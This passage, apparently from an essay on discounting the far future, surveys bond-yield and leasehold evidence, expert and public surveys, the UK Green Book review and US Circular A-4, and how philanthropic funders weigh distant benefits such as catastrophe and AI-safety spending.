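The arrival date may also depend on what developers and governments choose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) asks when to deploy superintelligence if only the interests of existing people count. Because those people would die of other causes without it, he finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, although a badly managed pause could do more harm than good.

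A pause would let safety researchers study the system itself, which would remove much of Ord's nearsightedness problem, so a funder has reason to keep some money in reserve. But a brief pause would not leave enough time to train new researchers or build laboratories, so the funder would have to pay for those beforehand.

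## What market prices and surveys show

To learn how people weigh the distant future, economists usually study prices or ask experts. Both kinds of evidence describe what people do or think, so neither can show that a process for dividing money must discount. Economists can still use them to test the weaker claim that people discount at one constant rate.

### Two centuries of American bonds

The yield on a government bond is the return investors require for giving up money today. In *Discounting the distant future*, Newell and Pizer (2003) collected yields on long-term American government bonds for every year from 1798 to 1999 and subtracted expected inflation from 1950 onwards. The real rate averaged about 4 per cent and moved slowly, sometimes staying one or two percentage points away from its trend for 20 to 40 years.

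Weitzman's result that the lowest possible rate eventually dominates depends on rates staying high or low for long periods. If high and low years cancelled out quickly, every possible future would have about the same average rate.

Newell and Pizer fitted a mean-reverting model and a random walk to the record. In the mean-reverting model, the interest rate tends to return to a long-run average. In the random walk, shocks have permanent effects on the rate. They started each model at 4 per cent in 2000, simulated 100,000 paths over 400 years and averaged the resulting discount weights.

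| Years until payment | Value today of $100 at a constant 4% | Mean-reverting model | Random walk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $1.98 | $2.61 | $5.09 |
| 200 | $0.04 | $0.10 | $1.54 |
| 300 | less than a cent | $0.01 | $0.89 |
| 400 | less than a cent | less than a cent | $0.66 |

In the random walk model, the certainty-equivalent rate falls to 2 per cent after 100 years, 1 per cent after 200 and 0.5 per cent after 300. In the mean-reverting model, it stays above 3 per cent for two centuries and reaches 1 per cent only after 400 years. Although neither model gives exponential discount weights, a planner using them would not reverse decisions merely because time has passed, since the planner changes the rate only after seeing how interest rates have moved.

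A payment due in 400 years is worth about 330 times as much under the random walk as under the mean-reverting model, and standard statistical tests don't establish which model is right. Newell and Pizer prefer the random walk because actual rates from the late 1930s onwards were below the entire 95 per cent range that a mean-reverting model would have forecast in 1899, and forecasts from other dates had similar errors. This is a sensible reason to prefer the random walk for forecasts of a few decades, but nobody can check a 400-year forecast against 202 years of data.

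### When real rates turn negative

Both of those models rule out negative rates. *Uncertain growth and the value of the future* (Masoliver, Montero and colleagues, 2018) compiled interest rates and inflation for 14 countries, over periods of 87 to 318 years. It found that real rates were negative about a quarter of the time, meaning that lenders got back less purchasing power than they had lent.

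The team therefore used a model in which the rate can fall below zero. It fluctuates around a mean m, with shocks of size k, and returns to the mean at speed α. In the long run, the discount weights fall at the rate

r∞ = m − k²/(2α²)

For the United States, m is 2.6 per cent and the last term is about 0.5 percentage points, so the long-run rate is 2.1 per cent. Nine countries have positive long-run rates, averaging about 2 per cent. The other five (Chile, Germany, Italy, Japan and Spain) have negative rates, which would make money worth more the later it arrives. Masoliver and colleagues don't recommend using the negative rates. Four of the five countries had runaway inflation, and people who abandon bonds for land and gold may earn returns much higher than bond yields.

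In this model, the weights settle into an exponential decline within about 30 years. Interest-rate records are therefore compatible with both exponential and non-exponential discounting, depending on how the modeller allows rates to drift.

The long-run rate is also very uncertain. When Masoliver and colleagues split each country's record into four equal blocks, the estimates for the United States ranged from 0.3 to 3.8 per cent. A payment in year 500 has a weight of about 0.22 at the lower rate and six billionths at the higher one. They say their average of 2 per cent supports Stern's 1.4 per cent over the 4 per cent they attribute to Nordhaus. That support is weak, because the estimates vary this widely even for a country as stable as the United States.

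### Leaseholds and freeholds

Few bonds last more than several decades, so both studies had to extrapolate. Housing provides more direct evidence. In England, Wales and Singapore, people can buy a home permanently (a freehold) or for a fixed term, often 99 or 999 years (a leasehold). The property returns to the freeholder when the lease ends, so the price difference between a freehold and an otherwise identical leasehold is what buyers will pay now for all the rent after that date.

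Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, analysed almost 1.4 million sales of flats in England and Wales between 2004 and 2013, and about 380,000 private sales in Singapore between 1995 and 2013. They adjusted the prices for location, size, age and other features. If rents grow at a rate g and buyers discount them at a rate r, a lease with T years left should cost less than a freehold by the fraction

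exp(−(r − g)T)

The table shows their estimates for England and Wales. The last column applies the formula to a lease in the middle of each range.

| Years left on the lease | Price below freehold | Implied r − g |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80–99 | 16% | 2.0% |
| 100–124 | 10% | 2.1% |
| 125–149 | 8% | 1.8% |
| 150–300 | 3% | 1.6% |
| 700 or more | no clear difference | – |

In Singapore, leases with 96 to 100 years left cost 11.8 per cent less than freeholds, which implies an annual discount rate about 2.2 percentage points above rent growth. Real rents grow by about 0.5 per cent a year, and Giglio and colleagues conclude that buyers discount rents more than 100 years away at less than 2.6 per cent a year.

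Housing as a whole earns much more than that, about 7 to 9 per cent a year after inflation. Even if housing returned only 6.5 per cent a year and rents grew by 2 per cent, a constant discount rate would make a 100-year lease only about 1 per cent cheaper than a freehold. The actual gap is 10 to 15 per cent. Buyers must therefore discount near rents at a high rate and distant rents at a much lower one. This is the best market evidence against a constant rate, because people actually buy and sell claims to these distant rents.

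Leasehold flats could also be cheaper because they are worse or come with more restrictions. Giglio and colleagues checked this with about 29,000 rental listings in London and found no systematic difference in rent between freeholds and leases of different lengths. Buyers also pay about the same for very long leases as for freeholds, so they don't seem to pay extra just to own a freehold.

The very long leases provide little information about discounting, however. If r − g is 1.6 per cent, all the rent after year 700 accounts for about a thousandth of 1 per cent of a freehold's price, which is far too little to detect. But a later estimate for Singapore condominiums puts freehold prices about 3 to 5 per cent above those of 999-year leases. That would imply that r − g is only about 0.3 per cent, so the rate beyond 300 years remains unsettled.

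A buyer may pay more for a freehold than a leasehold simply because they expect the next buyer to do the same, without caring about anyone living in the next century. The price also depends on there being tenants, courts and a land registry when the lease ends. If buyers fear that these will disappear, freeholds lose some of their extra value, but an economist can't separate the effect of that fear from ordinary worries about rents. No market puts a price on humanity's survival, because nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that everyone would die.

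### What economists recommend

Researchers can use surveys to ask directly about public decisions. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) used replies from 2,160 economists on the real interest rate they considered appropriate for projects to limit climate change. The median was 3 per cent and the mean about 4 per cent, but the replies ranged from −3 to 27 per cent.

Weitzman assumed that each economist favoured a constant rate, and averaged their discount weights instead of their rates. The positive replies closely fitted a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long upper tail, which gives a benefit in year t a weight of about

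(1 + t/63)^(−2.54)

This has the same form as the weights for a funder who is unsure of the hazard rate. The weight is 0.09 in year 100, compared with 0.018 at a constant 4 per cent, and 0.006 in year 400, compared with about one ten-millionth. The survey has strongly influenced governments that use declining rates.

Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, point out that whether this averaging makes sense depends on what the economists meant. The words "interest rate" suggest they were forecasting market returns, though the reference to climate change may have prompted them to give ethical opinions. If so, there is a case for averaging the weights, because asking more people doesn't remove an ethical disagreement. But a majority vote would instead choose the median rate of 3 per cent at every date, which is exponential discounting.

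If the replies were forecasts, each additional one should reduce the uncertainty. With n independent forecasts whose errors have variance σ², the rate for a payment H years away is

average forecast − ½σ²H/n

If the 2,160 forecasts were independent, the last term would lower the 400-year rate by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. They are not independent, because economists read the same papers. But even if the sample contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the 400-year rate would still be 72 per cent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 per cent under Weitzman's method. Freeman and Groom calculate that his method triples the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. We can't tell from the survey which reading is right, because Weitzman didn't ask the economists how they reached their answers, and he invited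 them to give a gut feeling.

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, reduced this ambiguity by asking about each part of the discount rate separately. In 2014 they contacted 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. They asked these experts to advise an international organisation on projects whose effects last for generations, and to give average values for more than 100 years ahead. A total of 197 replied in time, and 185 gave numbers.

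| Answer | Median | Mean | Range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social discount rate | 2.0% | 2.27% | 0 to 10% |
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 1.10% | 0 to 8% |
| η | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0 to 5 |
| Growth in consumption per head | 1.6% | 1.70% | −2 to 5% |
| Risk-free interest rate | 2.0% | 2.38% | 0 to 6% |

More than three-quarters of the economists surveyed would accept an overall discount rate of 2 per cent. They agreed much less about pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, and 38 per cent gave a figure between 0 and 0.1 per cent, but the mean was above 1 per cent.

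Most of the economists surveyed didn't get their overall rate from the Ramsey rule. If we put each economist's own values for δ, η and growth into the rule, the average result is 3.48 per cent, 1.21 percentage points above the average rate they recommended. Their comments help explain the gap. Those who mentioned uncertainty recommended rates about 0.7 points lower than the others, and those who mentioned the growing scarcity of environmental goods recommended rates about 1 point lower.

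The economists' wide acceptance of 2 per cent doesn't show that they endorse exponential discounting either. Drupp and colleagues asked for a single number, so respondents couldn't enter a declining rate, and declining rates were among the subjects they raised most often in their comments.

### Economists and philosophers

Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, put the same questions to philosophers who had published on discounting. They found only 46, of whom 29 replied. Fifteen gave any numbers, and some questions received as few as 10 answers, partly because many philosophers were reluctant to reduce the problem to a few parameters. The comparison is therefore much less reliable than the survey of economists.

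The philosophers' mean overall rate was 2.27 per cent, the same as the economists', and their median was 2.4 per cent. All but one of those who gave an acceptable range included 2 per cent in it. But the philosophers gave lower figures for pure time preference. An earlier working paper by Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, reports that 64 per cent of the philosophers who answered chose zero, compared with 25 per cent of the economists. It gives the philosophers' median as zero, while the published paper uses 0.075 per cent in its climate calculations.

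The two groups can agree on the overall rate because the philosophers' median for η was higher, at 1.25 compared with the economists' 1. With growth of 1.7 per cent, the Ramsey rule gives 0.075 + 1.25 × 1.7 = 2.2 per cent for the philosophers' medians and 0.5 + 1 × 1.7 = 2.2 per cent for the economists'. When Nesje and colleagues used the two sets of medians in a climate model, both led to about 1.4°C of warming by the end of the century.

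This agreement depends on people getting richer. For a project that saves lives, a funder may leave out the growth term, leaving only pure time preference. A life saved in 500 years then has a weight of 0.69 at the philosophers' median rate and 0.08 at the economists'. Two advisers who both recommend 2 per cent for roads and power stations could therefore differ by a factor of more than eight on the value of preventing a catastrophe 500 years away.

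Even the separate answers on pure time preference partly reflect the risk of extinction, which was the most common reason economists and philosophers gave for a rate above zero. One economist suggested about 0.2 per cent to cover catastrophic risk. Someone who gives this reason may care equally about all generations, so the survey probably overstates how many experts think later people matter less.

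### What the public would trade

Members of the public also differ widely in patience. *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (2025) estimates pure time preference and η for 79,273 people in 76 countries and calculates the social cost of carbon implied by their preferences. These differences greatly raise the cost because, as with Weitzman's economists, the most patient people dominate the long-run average.

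Preferences about lives may differ from preferences about money. In 1994 the economist Maureen Cropper and two colleagues published surveys of 3,000 American households, in which people chose between programmes that would save lives now and others that would save more lives later. For the median respondent, saving one person today was as good as saving 6 people in 25 years or 45 people in 100 years. These answers imply a discount rate of about 7.2 per cent a year over the first 25 years and 2.7 per cent over the next 75, so they don't fit exponential discounting, which uses a constant rate.

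Surveys in which people choose a programme that saves lives now over one that saves lives later may not show that they care less about later lives. They may expect medicine to improve, or doubt that a promise to save people in a century will be kept. In 2003 the decision researcher Shane Frederick reported that the answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. When he asked people to compare one death from pollution next year with one death from pollution in 100 years, many said the two were equally bad. Both deaths are stated to occur in that question, so doubts about whether a programme will work are less likely to affect the answer. The difference between these answers and the programme choices would be expected if many people choose the earlier programme because they trust it more.

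## What governments and funders do

Officials have to choose a discount rate even though economists, philosophers and the public disagree about it. Britain publishes its rates in the Green Book, the Treasury's guide to comparing the costs and benefits of public projects. The United States publishes its rates in Circular A-4, which tells federal agencies how to analyse proposed regulations. The two governments discount at different rates and for different reasons, and both have changed their rates since 2023.

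### The Green Book before the review

From 2003 to 2026, the Green Book's main rate was 3.5 per cent. The Treasury reached it by adding a term, L, to the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + ηg + L = 0.5 + 1 × 2 + 1 = 3.5 per cent

L was an allowance for catastrophic risk. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) say it covered existential risk, individuals' risk of death and the risk of a project becoming obsolete, in unspecified proportions. If the whole 1 per cent were a yearly risk of extinction, humanity would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. Stern's allowance for extinction was a tenth as large.

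The Treasury discounted health at 1.5 per cent because it thought the growth term in the formula did not apply to health. L made up two-thirds of that rate, so the vaguest term in the formula had the most influence on the value of future health.

HM Treasury's Green Book also lowered the rate to 3 per cent for years 31 to 75 and 2.5 per cent after that. Since 2018, it has limited these calculations to 125 years. A benefit in year 125 therefore had a weight of about 0.027, and a benefit in year 126 had none. No constant rate produces this pattern, so the discounting was not exponential.

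### What the review changed

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* concluded that reviewing the discount rate could make assessments of transformational long-term projects fairer. For this review, the Treasury appointed Mark Freeman and Ben Groom, the economists who had questioned Weitzman's way of averaging survey replies. They recommended a main rate of 3 per cent.

| Part of the rate | Old value | Recommended value |
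| --- | --- | --- |
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Growth term, ηg | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1.25 × 1.5 = 1.875 |
| Rare economic disasters | – | −0.5 |
| Adjustment to fit other evidence | – | 0.125 |
| L | 1 | 1 |
| Total, in per cent | 3.5 | 3.0 |

Freeman and Groom thought the old growth figure, the average for 1949 to 1999, was too high. Their new term for rare disasters lowers the rate because the prospect of a severe slump gives people more reason to save. The first three terms add up to 1.875 per cent, which they rounded up to 2 per cent to match their survey, foreign guidelines and the return on inflation-linked government bonds.

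L stayed at 1 per cent, but its meaning changed. It now accounts for most public projects bringing larger benefits when the country is already doing well. A toll bridge, for example, carries less traffic in a recession, when people most need the money. Freeman and Groom's economic models supported a premium of about 0.5 per cent, financial market data gave 1.9 per cent, and survey replies were closer to 1 per cent. The final figure is a reasonable compromise, but it does not follow from the need to divide a budget.

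The risk of catastrophe used to raise the discount rate, but it lowers the rate under the recommended new formula. The new term covers disasters whose survivors are poorer and therefore gain more from an extra pound. The formula has no separate term for extinction, which leaves no survivors. Leaving it out makes little difference to a road that lasts 30 years, but a yearly extinction risk of 0.1 per cent would cut the expected value of a benefit in year 500 by about 39 per cent.

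Freeman and Groom also recommend lower rates for what they call social insurance projects, whose benefits come mainly when society is in serious trouble. Their examples include preparing for pandemics and preventing the largest terrorist attacks. For these projects L is −0.5 per cent, and a department must persuade the Treasury that its project qualifies.

| Schedule | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 | Later years |
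| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old standard rates | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | Left out |
| Recommended standard rates | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% | Explicit welfare analysis |
| Recommended social insurance rates | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% | Explicit welfare analysis |

The recommended rates fall over time because long-run economic growth is uncertain. Freeman and Groom examined British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary fluctuations were too small and brief to justify a large fall. The possibility that growth will stay low for a very long time does justify a large fall, though a smaller one than in the old schedule, which relied on American interest rates.

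Beyond 125 years, they want officials to analyse people's well-being directly, because small errors in the discount rate have enormous effects over such periods. Combining the lowest values in their plausible ranges for δ, η, growth and rare disasters gives a risk-free rate of zero, while combining the highest gives about 3.1 per cent. A benefit in year 200 would have a weight of 1 at the lower rate and about 0.002 at the higher one.

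The review keeps the rate of pure time preference (δ) at 0.5 per cent and recommends that the Treasury stop repeating very long-term calculations with δ at zero. That would be a loss, since removing δ raises the weight of a benefit in year 100 by about 65 per cent, and ministers should know when a decision depends on δ. Freeman and Groom propose that officials instead report the undiscounted benefits for each period, so that people can discuss fairness between generations separately. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether a different δ would change the decision.

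The government cut the main rate to 3 per cent in its autumn 2026 Budget. University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

Those reviews matter because officials who restart a schedule of falling discount rates at each appraisal can reverse their plans, like the funder with moving hyperbolic weights. Suppose they can secure a benefit of £100 million in year 30 or £220 million in year 60. At the recommended standard rates, the first is worth £41.2 million today and the second £43.2 million, so they plan for the second. If they restart the schedule in year 30, the second is then worth £90.6 million, less than the £100 million they could have immediately, so they will switch to the first even if they have learnt nothing new about growth.

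### Circular A-4

In guidance issued in 2003, the US government told agencies to calculate costs and benefits at discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate approximated the return that savers received on government debt, and the higher rate approximated the average pre-tax return on private capital. The case for the higher rate is Samida and Weisbach's argument about alternative uses of money.

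Britain also based its discount rate on the return to private capital until 2003, when it switched to social time preference. That same year, the United States kept the return to private capital as the basis for one of its two rates.

Besides the calculations at 3 and 7 per cent, the Circular allowed agencies to add one at a lower positive rate if a rule would affect later generations. It noted that published estimates for such cases ranged from 1 to 3 per cent.

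In November 2023, the Biden administration replaced the two rates with a single default of 2 per cent, mainly because returns on government debt had fallen. It also set lower rates for effects in the distant future. On 31 January 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on deregulation that told the budget office to revoke the 2023 guidance and reinstate the 2003 version. The order was not a response to new evidence about economic growth or human survival.

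### The value of preventing a loss in 200 years

The table shows how much a government should be willing to pay today, under each set of rates, for a project that would prevent a loss of a trillion pounds or dollars in 200 years. The British schedules do not cover year 200, so the calculation extends their last rate.

| Rates | Present value |
| --- | --- |
| Green Book, old standard rates | £4.3 billion |
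| Green Book review, standard rates | £8.4 billion |
| Green Book review, social insurance rates | £161 billion |
| Circular A-4 of 2003, at 7% | $1.3 million |
| Circular A-4 of 2003, at 3% | $2.7 billion |
| Circular A-4 of 2003, at 1% for later generations | $137 billion |
| Circular A-4 of 2023, at a constant 2% | $19 billion |

The highest figure is about 120,000 times the lowest. Even within the 2003 Circular, the benefits of a $1 billion project clearly exceed its cost at 3 per cent but fall far short of it at 7 per cent. The 2023 version's figure would rise above $19 billion under the lower rates it allowed for distant effects.

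The old Green Book figure of £4.3 billion is too high, because the 125-year limit would have excluded the loss from the calculation. The £161 billion figure applies only if people would already be much poorer when the loss occurred, which would make preventing it especially valuable.

These governments all discount, which is some evidence that a discount rate is convenient for comparing thousands of ordinary projects, but not that they have no alternative. The British schedule has not been exponential since 2003, and the 2026 review recommends a different method for the distant period in which the black-box argument is supposed to apply. The American changes show that a new administration can multiply or divide the weight given to the distant future without changing any budget.

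### When the project reduces the catastrophe

The old L was vague, but its more serious fault was that it made a fixed allowance for catastrophe. A fixed allowance assumes that the government's choice doesn't affect the danger, so it gives the wrong answer for projects designed to reduce that danger.

Suppose L consists entirely of a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, which a project would remove permanently. People enjoy one unit of benefit in each year they survive. For simplicity, the old 3.5 per cent rate applies in all years. A benefit of one unit a year for ever is worth 1 divided by the discount rate.

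Without the project, the future is worth 1/0.035, or about 28.6 units. With the project, L disappears and the future is worth 1/0.025, or 40 units, so the project is worth about 11.4 units. But an official who uses 3.5 per cent in both cases gets 28.6 each time and concludes that preventing extinction is worth nothing.

A more careful official might list the improved chance of survival as a benefit of the project. That chance is 1 percentage point higher after one year and 63 points higher after a century. If the official still discounts these gains at 3.5 per cent, the project appears to be worth about 6.3 units, little more than half its true value. This figure is too low because the 3.5 per cent rate includes L, which discounts the gains for a danger the project has already removed.

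The same fault makes dangerous projects look safe. If a new technology raised the yearly risk from 1 to 2 per cent, the true value of the future would fall from 28.6 to about 22.2 units, but a calculation with a fixed L would show no loss. Broome's approach avoids these errors because it gives each option its own chance of survival.

The review's social insurance rates are an improvement for disasters that leave survivors. Suppose a pandemic programme would prevent an expected loss of £1 billion in year 50. Preventing that loss is worth £197 million today at the old standard rates, £251 million at the recommended standard rates and £524 million at the social insurance rates. Officials still have to estimate how much the programme reduces the chance or severity of a pandemic.

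A large enough project could also make the new formula wrong. The rate is half a percentage point lower because severe disasters are possible, so a programme that made them much rarer would remove part of the reason for the reduction. Freeman and Groom accept that the biggest projects may change the growth of the whole economy, and say a standard discount rate does not suit such projects.

### How philanthropic funders handle time

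Private funders don't have to follow an official schedule. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, assigns fixed weights to separate future periods in its 2026 cross-cause fund. This can produce a stepped discount function. For example, a fund might give full weight to the next 20 years, half weight to the following 80 and a tenth to the 400 after that. A benefit in year 21 would then count as much as one in year 100, and five times as much as one in year 101.

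Such weights are simple and let donors see what they are choosing, but the boundaries are arbitrary. In the example, a project could lose four-fifths of its value because its benefits arrived a year late. Fixed weights can also repeat the mistake with L. If a fund gives the distant period a low weight partly because people may not survive until then, it should raise that weight for projects that make survival more likely.

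In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, the economist Matt Clancy compared the benefits of faster scientific progress with the danger that it would help people create deadly pathogens. He discounted future effects by 2 per cent a year to account for the chance that the world changes so much that today's forecasts no longer apply. On average, this would happen after 50 years. At that rate, an effect forecast for 100 years from now has about 13 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and an effect 200 years away has about 2 per cent.

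This is a sensible way to treat the ordinary benefits of research, since nobody can say what a discovery made today will contribute to the economy of 2226. It is less suitable for extinction, because changes in technology or politics don't make it less certain that an extinct humanity will stay extinct. It does get harder to predict, further into the future, how good the lost future would have been and whether something else would have ended it.

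Clancy's rate is also the default rate in the 2023 Circular and the median recommendation in the survey by Drupp and colleagues. The Circular's figure came mainly from bond returns, while many of the economists surveyed were thinking about growth and time preference. The same rate can therefore have different justifications, and new evidence about bond returns would be a reason to change only some of these three figures.

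Some of the largest decisions about when to spend don't involve a published discount rate. In May 2025, Bill Gates announced that his foundation would spend about $200 billion over 20 years and close at the end of 2045. It had originally planned to continue for decades after its founders' deaths. Gates said there were too many urgent problems for him to hold on to money that could help people now. That is a reason to spend early even if later people matter just as much, because a child who dies of malaria this year can't benefit from a larger grant in 2060.

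The Patient Philanthropy Fund, which the charity Founders Pledge set up in 2021, takes the opposite approach. It invests donations so that it can make larger grants later, possibly centuries from now, when its managers may know more about which opportunities are best. Donors can prefer to wait without caring more about future people than Gates does.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving later that year) invited proposals for technical AI safety research and planned to grant about $40 million within five months. A funder that gives no weight to anyone born after 2050 might make the same grants as one that cares equally about every generation, if both think dangerous AI could arrive soon.
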